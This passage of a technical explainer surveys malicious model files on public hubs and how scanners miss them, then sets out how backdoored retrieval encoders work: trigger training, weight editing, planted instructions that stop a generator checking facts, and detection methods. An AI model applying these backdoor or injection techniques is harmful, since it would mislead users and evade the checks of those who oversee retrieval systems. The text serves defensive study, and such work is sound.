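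Safetensors protects only the weights file. A repository with harmless safetensors weights can still have an auto_map entry that points to malicious Python, and the attack Pluto Security describes needs only a configuration file. The privacy-filter copy of May 2026 infected people through a script they ran themselves. GGUF also restricts a file to defined kinds of data, but one of them is the chat template, which the software that loads the file then runs as a program.

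Safetensors doesn't show whether the numbers are honest, either, so a backdoored encoder in this format will load without complaint.

### How hub scanners read a model file

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on the repository's page. It uses PickleScan, an open-source tool, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. If their results differ, the hub shows the most severe one, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). This reduces the chance that a malicious file gets through with no warning, but it also allows one oversensitive scanner to cause a false alarm.

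Most scanners are static, meaning they inspect a file without loading it. A static scanner for pickle lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. This takes a fraction of a second to a few seconds per file. However, a function's name often doesn't show what the file does with it. Qin and colleagues give the example of getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers use it, but YOLO models also use it to rebuild one of their components.

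Two newer research tools try to determine what a file does. ModelShield, by Ali and Case, loads and runs each model in an isolated process and records its requests to the operating system. It flags harmful patterns, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address. DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, steps through the pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones, keeps the steps that matter, and asks a language model whether they look like ordinary loading.

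### How often the scanners are wrong

Both teams compared their tools with existing ones. In the table, the miss rate is the share of malicious files that a scanner accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flagged.

| Scanner | Missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues | Missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
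| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| ModelAudit | not tested | not tested | 2.4% | 36.1% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield | not tested | not tested | 44.0% | 0% |

Qin and colleagues score each scanner only on the files it could read, which makes some of the tools look better. ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of their 1,051 files. It missed seven of the 83 malicious files that it could read, which gives its miss rate of 8.4%. Including the nine malicious files that it couldn't read, it failed to flag 16 of 92, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect score likewise excludes at least seven malicious files that it couldn't read.

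The two tests of PickleScan seem to give contradictory results, although they share 83 malicious files and all 252 of Ali and Case's harmless files. On these harmless files, Ali and Case counted 16 false alarms, while the totals that Qin and colleagues report imply about 95. The results probably differ because Qin and colleagues counted an unfamiliar function as an alarm, while Ali and Case counted only functions known to be dangerous. Counting unfamiliar functions catches every malicious file that PickleScan can open, but produces roughly six times as many false alarms.

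Fickling's results are harder to explain. It missed almost no malicious files in one test and almost all of them in the other. Ali and Case report that it couldn't read PyTorch's file archives and crashed on some instructions, and the two teams may have used different versions. In both tests it flagged almost every harmless file, so at its default settings it would be useless as an automatic filter anyway.

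ModelShield's miss rate was 44%, but most of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran. Sixteen only printed a message, for example, which suggests that researchers wrote them to demonstrate the method. Four more were broken or incomplete. Others needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught five of these once Ali and Case had installed the missing packages. Because ModelShield can only detect harmful behaviour that occurs during the test, Ali and Case recommend running it alongside static scanners.

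DITTO's near-perfect score comes from a benchmark its own developers assembled, and the score depends on which language model makes the final judgement. When Qin and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also add text to a malicious file to trick the language model into classifying the file as harmless. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

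ModelScan and PickleScan did much worse on malicious models from the hub. Of the 41 that Ali and Case found there, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. This comparison favours ModelShield because it had found all 41 in the first place. Ali and Case partly corrected for this by running the static scanners on 10,000 models. Manual inspection confirmed eight malicious models among the scanners' results, and ModelShield had detected five of them.

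In the same check, the static scanners together flagged 565 of the 10,000 models, and 557 of these were harmless. Malicious models are so rare that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Hugging Face's own labels have a similar problem. Among the popular pickle files that Qin and colleagues examined, 8,859 had a valid result from the hub, which labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Manual inspection found nothing malicious in any of the 21. Developers who often see warnings on harmless models may well start to ignore the warnings.

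Attackers can also test their files against the public scanners before uploading them. Researchers have bypassed every widely used static scanner. Ali and Case tested four of these scanners against 29 published evasion methods, and the best scanner caught 19. ModelShield caught all 29, though its developers knew of these methods when they tested it. Other researchers have found gaps in the hub's combined system. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that PickleScan labelled all of the paper's demonstration attacks "not a pickle", although one was a malicious pickle file.

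At least one of the 41 models was a working attack that the hub's scanners had missed. It was presented as a Qwen2 model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes, and loading it gave an outsider control of the machine. It stayed up for three days without a warning and had 108 downloads when ModelShield found it. Later in 2026, ModelShield flagged a repository called minilm-finetuned, which was disguised as a variant of MiniLM, the shop's encoder family. Ali and Case detected it within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads.

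## How a backdoored encoder changes what is retrieved

An encoder's weights contain no instructions, but they determine the vector each text gets. When a customer asks a shop's assistant a question, harmless code on the server converts the question into a vector through a long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as the multipliers. In a clean encoder, adding "please" to the question hardly changes its vector. An attacker who controls the weights can make one word, the trigger, move the vector a long way, close to the vector of a passage the attacker wants the assistant to use. The search then works normally and returns that passage because it scores highest.

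To build such an encoder, an attacker can use the same training method as the builders of honest ones.

### How training pulls a question towards a passage

An encoder learns from pairs, each made of a question and a passage that answers it. For every pair, the training program also picks some passages that don't answer the question, known as negatives, and scores them all. It then calculates the contrastive loss:

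L(q, d⁺) = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, d)/τ) ]

Here q is the question, d⁺ the right passage, and s the similarity score that the search also uses. The sum covers the right passage and all the negatives. The temperature τ, a small positive number, controls how strongly differences in score affect the fraction. At a low temperature, even a slightly higher score for the right passage brings the fraction close to 1. The loss is near 0 when the right passage scores well above the negatives, and it grows when a negative scores higher. After each batch of pairs, the program changes the weights a little to lower the loss. Over many thousands of pairs, this moves questions close to their answers and away from other passages.

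The simplest way to add a backdoor is to include extra pairs in which the question contains the trigger and the attacker's passage takes the place of the right one. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, slightly simplified, the program then minimises

L = L_clean + λ L_attack

L_clean is the standard loss on ordinary questions, and it preserves normal retrieval. L_attack changes the ranking for questions that contain the trigger. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too large, the trigger works reliably, but the encoder may do badly on other questions, which a developer would soon notice.

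### A ranking that flips

The shop's encoder produces 384 numbers for each text, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose it places a question about returning headphones at (0.6, 0.8), the page on returning opened goods at (0.8, 0.6), and a page the attacker prefers at (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the inner product equals the cosine similarity. The right page scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The attacker's page scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6, so the assistant uses the right page.

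If the question contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder moves its vector to (1, 0). The right page then scores 0.8 and the attacker's page scores 1.0, so the ranking flips even though neither page's text nor vector has changed.

Take a temperature of 0.1 and only these two pages. For an honest encoder that ignores the trigger, the attack loss is log(1 + exp((0.96 − 0.6)/0.1)), or about 3.63. Once the triggered question has moved, it is log(1 + exp((0.8 − 1.0)/0.1)), or about 0.13. The attacker could get the same attack loss by moving every question to (1, 0), but the clean loss counts against that. With λ set to 1, the totals are:

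| Encoder | L_clean | L_attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: the trigger makes no difference | 0.027 | 3.627 | 3.654 |
| Crude: every question moves to (1, 0) | 2.127 | 0.127 | 2.254 |
| Backdoored: only triggered questions move | 0.027 | 0.127 | 0.154 |

A crude encoder would return the attacker's page to every customer, and the developer would notice in her first test. Training favours a backdoored encoder that returns the page only when a query contains the trigger, so she would find nothing wrong in testing unless she happened to type it.

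### Fetching a planted document

Most published attacks on encoders make the retriever return a text that the attacker has added to the corpus. The attacks differ in what triggers them and in who trains the encoder.

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an encoder in *TrojanRAG* to respond to two kinds of trigger. Meaningless strings such as "cf" suit an attacker who types the question, perhaps to generate a rumour and spread it. Ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?" let users who know nothing of the attack set off the backdoor. For each poisoned question, the researchers had a language model write passages supporting a false answer, then added those passages to the knowledge database. They trained the encoder on several triggers at once and tied each to its own kind of target so that the triggers wouldn't interfere with one another.

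On four question-answering datasets and four fairly small language models, the answer exactly matched the attacker's in 61 to 90% of cases. A system without the backdoor gave these false answers in at most 10% of cases, apart from one outlier of 57%. Accuracy on ordinary questions mostly stayed within about four points of the original, though it fell by eleven in one text-classification test. The planted passages could also bypass a model's refusals. When the attacker used the trigger, GPT-4 classified 29 to 92% of the answers to harmful requests as harmful, compared with less than 10% when the models received the requests directly.

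TrojanRAG assumes that the victim takes the encoder and the poisoned texts together as a ready-made knowledge package. The shop's developer indexes her own pages, so she would receive the encoder without the texts it was trained to retrieve.

A trigger can also be a whole topic, which users can't avoid by choosing other words. In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024), the attacker supplies a training dataset rather than an encoder. The dataset pairs questions about Alzheimer's disease or nutrition with one document. The attacker also supplies this document, which contains instructions for the generator to add a link or advertise a food delivery service. A victim who fine-tunes an encoder on this data unknowingly builds the backdoor into it.

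Clop and Teglia used Alibaba's gte-large-en-v1.5. They also tested planting a handful of documents without a backdoor, which shows how much the backdoor adds. The table gives the share of questions on the topic for which a planted document came first.

| Topic | Corpus | Planted documents only | With backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 3,633 medical documents | 63% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's disease | Over 5 million general documents | 17% | 99% |
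| Nutrition | 3,633 medical documents | 14% | 97% |
| Nutrition | Over 5 million general documents | 6% | 98% |

The backdoor helps the attacker most with a broad topic that has no single keyword, and least with Alzheimer's disease in the small corpus, where the name of the disease already links the question to the planted text.

Ranking first matters because a generator is more likely to follow an instruction near the top of the retrieved passages. Even there, the rate varied widely between models. In separate tests, Clop and Teglia got Llama-3 to follow planted instructions up to 91% of the time, but Vicuna at most 27%.

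The developer of the backdoored encoders would have had little reason to suspect them, because on ordinary medical questions they improved about as much as an encoder fine-tuned on honest data. The first result was relevant 48% of the time before fine-tuning, 52% after fine-tuning on honest data, and 51 or 52% after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

### Grammar mistakes as a trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues describe a backdoor in *Whispers in Grammars* (2024; retitled in 2025) that users trigger by accident when they make grammar mistakes. They collected 27 types of mistake from essays by learners of English and added such mistakes to a fifth of the training examples, in both the question and the passage that answers it. Each question kept its correct answer, so a reviewer would find bad grammar but no false matches. The encoder still learned to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical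 passages. The attacker then plants passages on any topic that contain similar mistakes.

The planted passages made up only 0.048% of the corpus. When a question contained mistakes, at least one planted passage appeared in the top five results in 9 to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset. For questions without mistakes, the rate was at most 1.5%, and the backdoored encoder found the right passage about as often as one without the backdoor.

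The small percentage, 0.048%, is a little misleading because the corpus was Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages, and that share is 10,000 passages. The attack counted as a success if any of them was retrieved. In a shop's corpus of 2,000 passages, the same share would be a single passage, and we can't infer from the experiment how often it would be retrieved.

Long and colleagues also found that training with hard negatives, a common way to improve encoders, strengthened this backdoor. Hard negatives are passages that share many words with the question but don't answer it. On one dataset, using only hard negatives raised the top-five success rate from 12.5% to 59.9%. The usual alternative takes negatives from other pairs in the same batch. Some of those contain grammar mistakes, so training pushes ungrammatical passages away from ungrammatical questions. Hard negatives come almost entirely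 from clean text, so they leave the link between ungrammatical questions and passages intact. But with only hard negatives, planted passages also appeared for 14.5% of questions without mistakes, which would make the attack easier to notice.

### Insecure code

In a coding assistant, the planted text can be code with a security hole. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that fetch code examples before writing new code. The trigger is a common word in programmers' requests, such as "file". The backdoored encoder links that word to a particular identifier, such as a variable name, that appears in the planted examples.

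Earlier attacks put the identifier where it fitted the surrounding code. The encoder could still match the request to the code by meaning, so it learned only a weak link to the identifier. Li and colleagues used the identifier to replace the part of the code least related to it. The encoder could then no longer rely on meaning to make the match and had to learn the link to the identifier. They also chose identifiers that are rare in ordinary code but common in vulnerable code, which makes the planted examples look natural.

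Li and colleagues planted vulnerable examples making up less than 0.05% of the knowledge base, and at least one reached the top five results in 51.29% of cases, compared with about 1% for BadCode, an earlier attack. In the targeted cases, more than 40% of the code that GPT-4o and DeepSeek then wrote was vulnerable. Li and colleagues also give a top-five rate of about 40%, perhaps for a wider range of settings, and once describe success as near-perfect, which neither figure supports. Planting is easier here than at the shop, because many coding assistants draw on public sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post.

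### Editing the weights directly

A planted falsehood may still fail after it reaches the generator, because the generator may recognise it as false. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested five earlier ways of planting text and found that their average success fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the system prompt told the generator to check the passages or use its own knowledge. An attacker could plant a second text that tells the generator not to check, but an encoder without a backdoor wouldn't retrieve it, because it has nothing to do with the user's question. Attackers can force a match by adding strings of odd words, but the result reads like gibberish, and generators tend to ignore it.

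DisarmRAG therefore alters the encoder to fetch the instruction when a user asks one chosen question. The question is itself the trigger, with no special word in it. Instead of fine-tuning the whole encoder, which would shift many vectors and spoil ordinary searches, Dai and colleagues train a separate network, the editor, to turn the usual training signal into a small change in a table of weights W:

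ΔW = U Vᵀ

If W has m rows and n columns, U is an m × r table and V an n × r table, with r much smaller than either m or n. For a 768 × 768 table with r = 4, 6,144 numbers determine all 589,824 changes. The edit can affect a text only to the extent that the text's internal representation lies along one of r directions. The editor chooses these directions to suit the target question and miss most others.

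The editor's loss again has two parts. A contrastive term pulls the chosen question and the planted instruction together, while keeping similar questions and harmless instructions apart from them. The other term penalises moving the chosen question or similar ones from their original positions. This penalty does not apply to the planted instruction, so it does most of the moving. In the two-number example, the question would stay at (0.6, 0.8) and the planted text would move there from (1, 0). The planted text would then score 1.0, just above the correct page's 0.96.

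If a shop hasn't pinned its encoder, a new revision that mainly changes how the encoder embeds questions containing a trigger could make the attack work with the shop's existing index as soon as the assistant restarts. DisarmRAG's edit would probably do little until the shop rebuilt its index, because the old index would still hold the planted text's old vector.

The attacker can't see the victim's system prompt, so Dai and colleagues tested many versions of the instruction against many protective prompts and kept the ones that worked against the most prompts. On one dataset, the complete attack produced the false answer 94% of the time with GPT-4o mini, 46 percentage points more than the best earlier method. It did about as well with two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 (94.75%) and QwQ (93%). The encoder's scores on a standard set of retrieval tests changed by less than 1%.

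DisarmRAG's advantage might be smaller against the shop. The test questions covered general knowledge, so a model could compare a passage with what it learned in training. The model has no independent knowledge of the shop's refund terms, so a planted falsehood about them might succeed without an instruction to stop checking.

Liu and colleagues' CAREAttack (2026) also edits an encoder's weights. According to Xu and colleagues, it affects only searches for chosen questions or prompts, as DisarmRAG does, but it can promote passages the attacker has selected as well as instructions.

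The main designs compare as follows:

| Attack | Trigger | How the weights change | What the attacker plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Odd strings or common phrases | Attacker fine-tunes the encoder | Passages supporting false answers |
| Clop and Teglia | A topic | Victim trains on poisoned data | One document with instructions |
| Long and colleagues | Grammar mistakes | Victim trains on poisoned data | Many ungrammatical passages |
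| Li and colleagues | A common word in a request for code | Attacker fine-tunes the encoder | Vulnerable code examples |
| Dai and colleagues | A chosen question | Attacker edits a small part of the weights | An instruction and false passages |
| Xu and colleagues | A word or symbol | Attacker fine-tunes the encoder | Nothing |

### Misleading a search agent without touching the corpus

An attacker who can't plant anything has to do harm with the victim's own documents. Xu and colleagues tried this in September 2026 on agentic search, in which the language model writes its own follow-up queries. In their set-up, every search includes the user's original question along with the agent's new query, so a trigger in the question is always present. The experiments don't cover agents that send only their own queries. The attacker can't predict those queries, and the backdoor might fail on a follow-up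 search if the agent happens to leave the trigger out.

The experiments used two public encoders, E5 and Contriever, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the agent and Wikipedia as the corpus. The agent saw the top three passages after each search. The simplest attack fine-tuned the encoders on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, with "author", "how" or "##" as the trigger. The poisoned examples trained the encoders to retrieve passages that the original encoder had ranked near the bottom. When the trigger is present, irrelevant passages replace the useful evidence in the top three.

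Xu and colleagues measured the answers by F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. Without the trigger, the backdoored encoders' scores were within 1.92 points of the originals, and the largest change was an improvement. With the trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points, for example from 55.85 to 24.97 on one dataset. Some agents gave up after five searches without answering, and others gave a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

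Users can set off the backdoor by accident if their questions contain the trigger word. On 90 ordinary questions that already contained the word "author", the backdoored encoders scored 13.9 to 34.7 points below the original ones. The more common the trigger word, the more users the attack affects. "Author" occurs in 0.8% of the questions in one of the datasets. "How" must be far more common in customers' questions, so a shop that installed the "how" version would probably receive complaints on the first day. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden might choose the name of a single product as the trigger.

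#### One document for every question

The targeted attack aims to make the encoder retrieve a single existing document for every question that contains the trigger. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral. At least 99.8% of questions containing the trigger word "author" retrieved that article in every round of searching, and it ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched about one extra time per question, apparently to find a better result.

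Some of the wrong answers seem to come from the article. The agent answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions, when asked about a Mexican racing driver and again when asked about the helicopter that carries the US president. Xu and colleagues caution that these examples don't prove how the agent reached its answers, but the article is the most likely explanation.

This attack is less well hidden than the simpler one. F1 fell by up to 2.37 points on questions without the trigger, and the cathedral appeared in the results for about 2 to 3% of them. The original encoders never returned it. A developer who read a few hundred ordinary results might notice the cathedral appearing repeatedly.

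#### Searches that go on too long

The third attack is meant to keep the agent searching. Xu and colleagues recorded complete searches and trained a judge, a separate model, to predict which passages an agent tends to read just before it stops. They then trained the encoder to rank other passages higher when the trigger is present. The table compares triggered questions with ordinary ones on the same encoder. Each cell gives the results for the two datasets.

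| Setting | Rounds of searching | Text to process | Time to finish | F1 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +16.4%, +24.9% | +13.5%, +19.9% | +6.2%, +27.0% | 12.6, 9.1 |
| Medium | +49.5%, +72.3% | +35.3%, +56.0% | +46.6%, +64.2% | 27.1, 20.4 |
| High | +78.5%, +87.9% | +81.1%, +86.8% | +80.0%, +125.9% | 28.9, 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues present this attack as a way to exhaust a victim's budget. The searches were short to begin with, so the large percentage increases amount to few extra rounds. At the highest setting, the average rose from 2.2 rounds to 4.0 on one dataset and from 1.5 to 2.9 on the other. If the shop pays its provider by the amount of text, a triggered question would cost a little under twice as much, which would do little damage to its budget unless the trigger were very common. At most six questions in a thousand produced more text than the agent's limit. The lost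 answers look like the greater harm, and this attack causes about as many as the other two.

All three sets of results come from an agent with about seven billion parameters. A more capable model might detect that the passages are irrelevant and either report this or answer from memory, but it could not use a page that the retriever never returns. Further training on clean data did not remove the simplest backdoor, as the section on detection explains.

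### Who would install such an encoder

All these attacks depend on someone adopting a checkpoint or training dataset supplied by an attacker. The shop's developer downloads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 from its usual account, so she probably wouldn't do this unless she mistook a fake repository for the genuine one or an attacker took over the genuine one.

Dai and colleagues argue that many developers choose variants by little-known publishers because they need a particular language, a specialised vocabulary or a smaller file. One popular encoder, bge-m3, has more than 355 fine-tuned variants and 67 compressed ones on Hugging Face, and a Korean variant has more than 85,000 downloads. Text encoders account for over 45% of the hub's downloads. Developers also choose by rank on MTEB, a public leaderboard for encoders. A backdoored encoder can rank as highly as a clean one, since the leaderboard's questions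 are unlikely to contain the trigger.

These figures show that an attacker would have people to target, but not that anyone has tried. The attack results all come from researchers' own experiments. The Korean variant also has far fewer downloads than the shop's encoder, and a new upload from an unknown account would normally get even fewer. The threat is more realistic for the shop's Portuguese branch, where the developer might have only a few encoders to choose from, none of them well known.

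An attack through poisoned training data requires more steps from the developer. She would have to fine-tune her own encoder on a stranger's dataset and, in Clop and Teglia's version, also add the stranger's document to her corpus. They acknowledge that this set-up is more complex than planting documents alone.

An attack that uses a backdoored encoder to retrieve a planted text works only if the victim adopts the encoder and the text gets into the corpus. An attacker who can plant a text, for example in a customer review, may not need the backdoor, as Zhang and colleagues showed with HIJACKRAG. The backdoor would mostly make retrieval more reliable. In Clop and Teglia's small medical corpus, the planted text ranked first for 97% of nutrition questions with the backdoor, up from 14% without it. That might justify the effort for an attacker with one valuable target, but a spammer would probably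 just post more reviews.

### What the attacker has to know about the corpus

An attacker who plants a text needs to know little about the documents around it. Li and colleagues tested an attacker who couldn't see the code collection and used a public dataset as a substitute. This attacker succeeded about as often as one with full knowledge.

An attacker who doesn't plant documents needs to know more about the corpus. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change the corpus but knows what is in it, and they use that knowledge to choose the training passages. The targeted attack also needs a document worth promoting that is already in the victim's collection. An attacker could plausibly meet both requirements for Wikipedia, published scientific papers or a programming language's official manual, since anyone can download them. The shop's help pages are public too, so an attacker could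 copy them and train an encoder to return the warranty terms whenever a customer mentions a refund. A company that searches its internal memos would be much harder to attack this way.

The copy might not need to be exact. If the shop rewrote a few sentences of the promoted page, the page's vector would probably change little, and triggered questions would still be close to it. The simplest attack may work with an even less exact copy, because it only has to move questions away from the useful passages, and almost any irrelevant passage can replace them. But Xu and colleagues kept the corpus fixed, so it is unknown how quickly their attacks weaken as documents change.

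An attacker who uploads an encoder to a public hub doesn't know who will download it. Tailoring the encoder to one shop's help pages makes sense only if the attacker can get that shop to install it. Otherwise, the better targets are collections that many applications search, such as Wikipedia or the documentation of a popular programming language.

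## Detecting and removing a backdoor in an encoder

Developers usually judge an encoder by its average score on a set of test questions. A backdoor hardly changes that average, even if some of the questions contain the trigger. In the two datasets that Xu and colleagues used to test detectors, "author" occurred in at most 3% of the questions. If "author" is the trigger and the backdoor lowers F1 by 30 points on each of those questions, the dataset's average falls by at most 0.9 points. A developer would probably attribute that drop to ordinary variation between encoders.

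A backdoored encoder can even score higher than a clean one. Li and colleagues tested their backdoored code retrievers on requests without the trigger and measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right result always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. In the main experiments, the backdoored retrievers scored 0.657 to 0.669 and the clean one scored 0.614, so a developer who chose the retriever with the highest score would have installed a backdoor.

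A detector has to measure something other than average quality. Most detectors come from research on classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as positive and negative reviews. An encoder has no such list, which makes the main methods harder to apply.

### Looking for unusual vectors

A backdoor moves the vectors of triggered questions, so they may lie apart from the others. Activation Clustering, as Xu and colleagues adapted it for retrieval, compresses the question vectors to at most 50 dimensions, splits them into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Spectral Signatures subtracts the average vector m from every question's vector and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. The score of a question x is

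score(x) = ((f(x) − m) · v)²

so a question that lies far out along this direction gets a high score.

Both methods need only the vectors of unlabelled questions, but some of those questions must contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in 0.8% of customer questions and the shop's developer examines 128 of them, she can expect about one to contain it.

With a classifier, a defender can examine each class separately. If an attacker has labelled pictures of dogs as cats, the dogs stand out among the cats. Customers' questions have no such labels, and they fall naturally into groups, so the smaller cluster may simply contain the questions about delivery.

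### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can use trigger inversion without having any questions that contain the trigger, because the method tries to reconstruct something that has the same effect. For a classifier, the defender looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign all inputs to a given class, and repeats this for every class. A class that needs an unusually small change is suspicious.

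A method called DECREE adapts this idea to image encoders. As *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes it, DECREE searches for a small patch that makes the vectors of many different images almost identical. It reports a backdoor if it finds such a patch covering less than a tenth of the image.

Finding a backdoor's trigger is harder in text than in images, because a program can make a pixel slightly darker but can't change a word slightly. The number of possible triggers is also huge. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words) allows Vᵏ triggers of length k. With 30,000 tokens, there are 900 million two-token triggers.

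Detectors for text can avoid this by searching for an artificial token vector u that need not match any real word. The version that Xu and colleagues tested puts u in front of many questions and adjusts it to maximise the average of

D_suspect(x, u) − 0.5 × D_clean(x, u)

D is the distance u moves the question's vector, measured as one minus the cosine similarity. A further small term keeps u about as long as a real token's vector. The subtraction accounts for words that change a question's meaning in any encoder. The detector then scores each question by how closely any of its tokens resembles u.

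The defender therefore needs the suspect encoder's weights and a clean encoder for comparison. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that most of the earlier methods it reviews also assume access to models known to be clean. Even with class labels, ordinary words can make the trigger hard to find. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examines a sentiment classifier that judges a text positive when it contains the trigger "Tell me seriously". The trigger ranked only 1,892nd by how strongly it pushed a text towards that verdict, because genuinely positive words such as "beautifully" and "wunderbar" have the same effect.

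### Changing the question slightly

Perturbation tests make small changes to a question and measure how much the search results change. Xu and colleagues insert eight harmless words, such as "please" and "briefly", one at a time and compare the top three results before and after, a measure they call TopK instability. A backdoor that always returns Pavia Cathedral makes the results suspiciously stable, while another backdoor might make them unusually unstable. The test requires only the search results, not the encoder's weights or a clean encoder.

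The tested version of RAP inserts the same words but measures how far the question's vector moves. STRIP joins the first half of a question to the second halves of others and measures how varied the retrieved documents are. A classifier with a backdoor tends to give a triggered input the same class whatever the defender mixes it with. A retriever chooses among thousands of documents, so adding a harmless word may change its results even if it has no backdoor. STRIP also discards any trigger in the second half of the question, which may partly explain its weak results.

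### Seven detectors on two backdoors

In September 2026 Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors on 1,000 questions, 30 of which contained the trigger word "author". They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered question higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. An AUROC of 0% also separates the two groups perfectly, but the triggered questions get the lower scores. Xu and colleagues therefore report the average distance from 50, which ranges from 0 (useless) to 50 (perfect).

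| Detector | What it needs besides questions | Simplest backdoor | Cathedral backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Question vectors | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| TopK instability | Search results | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| Activation Clustering | Question vectors | 41.22 | 35.29 |
| PICCOLO | Weights and a clean encoder | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and a clean encoder | 38.23 | 24.98 |
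| STRIP | Search results | 20.59 | 22.31 |
| RAP | Question vectors | 11.35 | 6.33 |

Five of the seven methods separate the simplest backdoor's questions well. The Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO results shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because both come from the same adapted code rather than the original methods.

The distances also make some detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. On the cathedral backdoor, Activation Clustering had an average distance of 35.29 but an average AUROC of only 68.14, so in some runs it must have rated clean questions as more suspicious than triggered ones. If all runs were about equally far from 50, this happened in roughly a quarter of them. A developer who doesn't know which questions contain the trigger can't tell when it has happened.

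False alarms are another difficulty. If she sets a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary questions, she gets about 49 false alarms from 970 ordinary questions and at most 30 correct detections. She might still find the trigger by reading the flagged questions, since "author" would appear in up to 38% of them but in only 3% of the full set. This approach is plausible, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

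The experiments also did not test whether the detectors can tell a backdoored encoder from a clean one. They measured how well each detector finds triggered questions when the encoder has a backdoor. Some questions will also score highest in a clean encoder, so ranking highest does not show that a backdoor exists. An attacker can also weaken most of the signals these detectors use before releasing the encoder, without disabling the backdoor.

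### Accidental detections in code retrieval

In December 2025 Li and colleagues tried to detect the vulnerable code that their attack plants in a collection. Activation Clustering found 55 to 75% of the planted examples, depending on the trigger, and Spectral Signatures found none. KillBadCode, which looks for tokens that seem out of place in code, found 55 to 70%.

KillBadCode detected poisoned examples by accident. It flagged harmless tokens that happened to occur in them, never the identifiers that Li and colleagues had inserted, and it flagged exactly the same tokens in a clean collection. Li and colleagues don't report how much harmless code any of the three methods would remove, so even the figures for Activation Clustering may be less impressive than they look.

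Spectral Signatures did best when Xu and colleagues looked for triggered questions, whose vectors the backdoor moves a long way. It failed completely when Li and colleagues looked for planted code that they had designed to resemble its surroundings. Because these are different tasks, a developer can't use the result for triggered questions to predict how well the method would detect planted text, or vice versa.

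### Scanning the whole encoder

A developer mostly wants to know whether to install an encoder at all, and AMDET, a detector built by Wang and colleagues, assesses the whole model. They designed it for the text encoders of CLIP and two related models, which match texts with images. When a text contains a trigger, a backdoored encoder's internal vectors for all the text's tokens become very similar, because the trigger draws most of the encoder's attention. AMDET searches for an artificial token vector that causes this effect and also makes the suspect encoder's output differ from that of a trusted model in the same family.

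Clean encoders can have such vectors by accident, and Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP. To distinguish accidental vectors from deliberate backdoors, AMDET changes the vector slightly in several directions and measures the loss. The loss usually forms a smooth bowl around a deliberate backdoor, whereas it forms an irregular surface around an accidental one.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models. It found 89% of the backdoors, and 92% of its alarms were correct. A scan took between five and six minutes on one graphics card and needed about 4,000 texts. In a separate test on CLIP, AMDET found at least 96% of the backdoors even when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it.

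On a public hub, false alarms could far outnumber real cases, as they do with file scanners. For one type of attack on CLIP, the published figures imply that AMDET flagged 40 of 300 backdoor-free models. If one encoder in a thousand had a backdoor, that rate would produce about 130 false alarms for each real case. On SigLIP, a related model, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors.

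Wang and colleagues didn't test encoders built for document retrieval. They also considered only triggers that send every text to the same target. The cathedral backdoor works roughly like this, but AMDET might miss DisarmRAG, which affects one chosen question, and Clop and Teglia's backdoor, whose trigger is a topic.

### Why further training leaves the backdoor in place

Many developers fine-tune a public encoder on their own data, and some may assume that this also removes any backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested this on an E5 encoder with the simplest backdoor. They trained it on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 passes through the data. In another series, they first pruned the encoder by removing the 30% of weights closest to zero, then trained it the same way.

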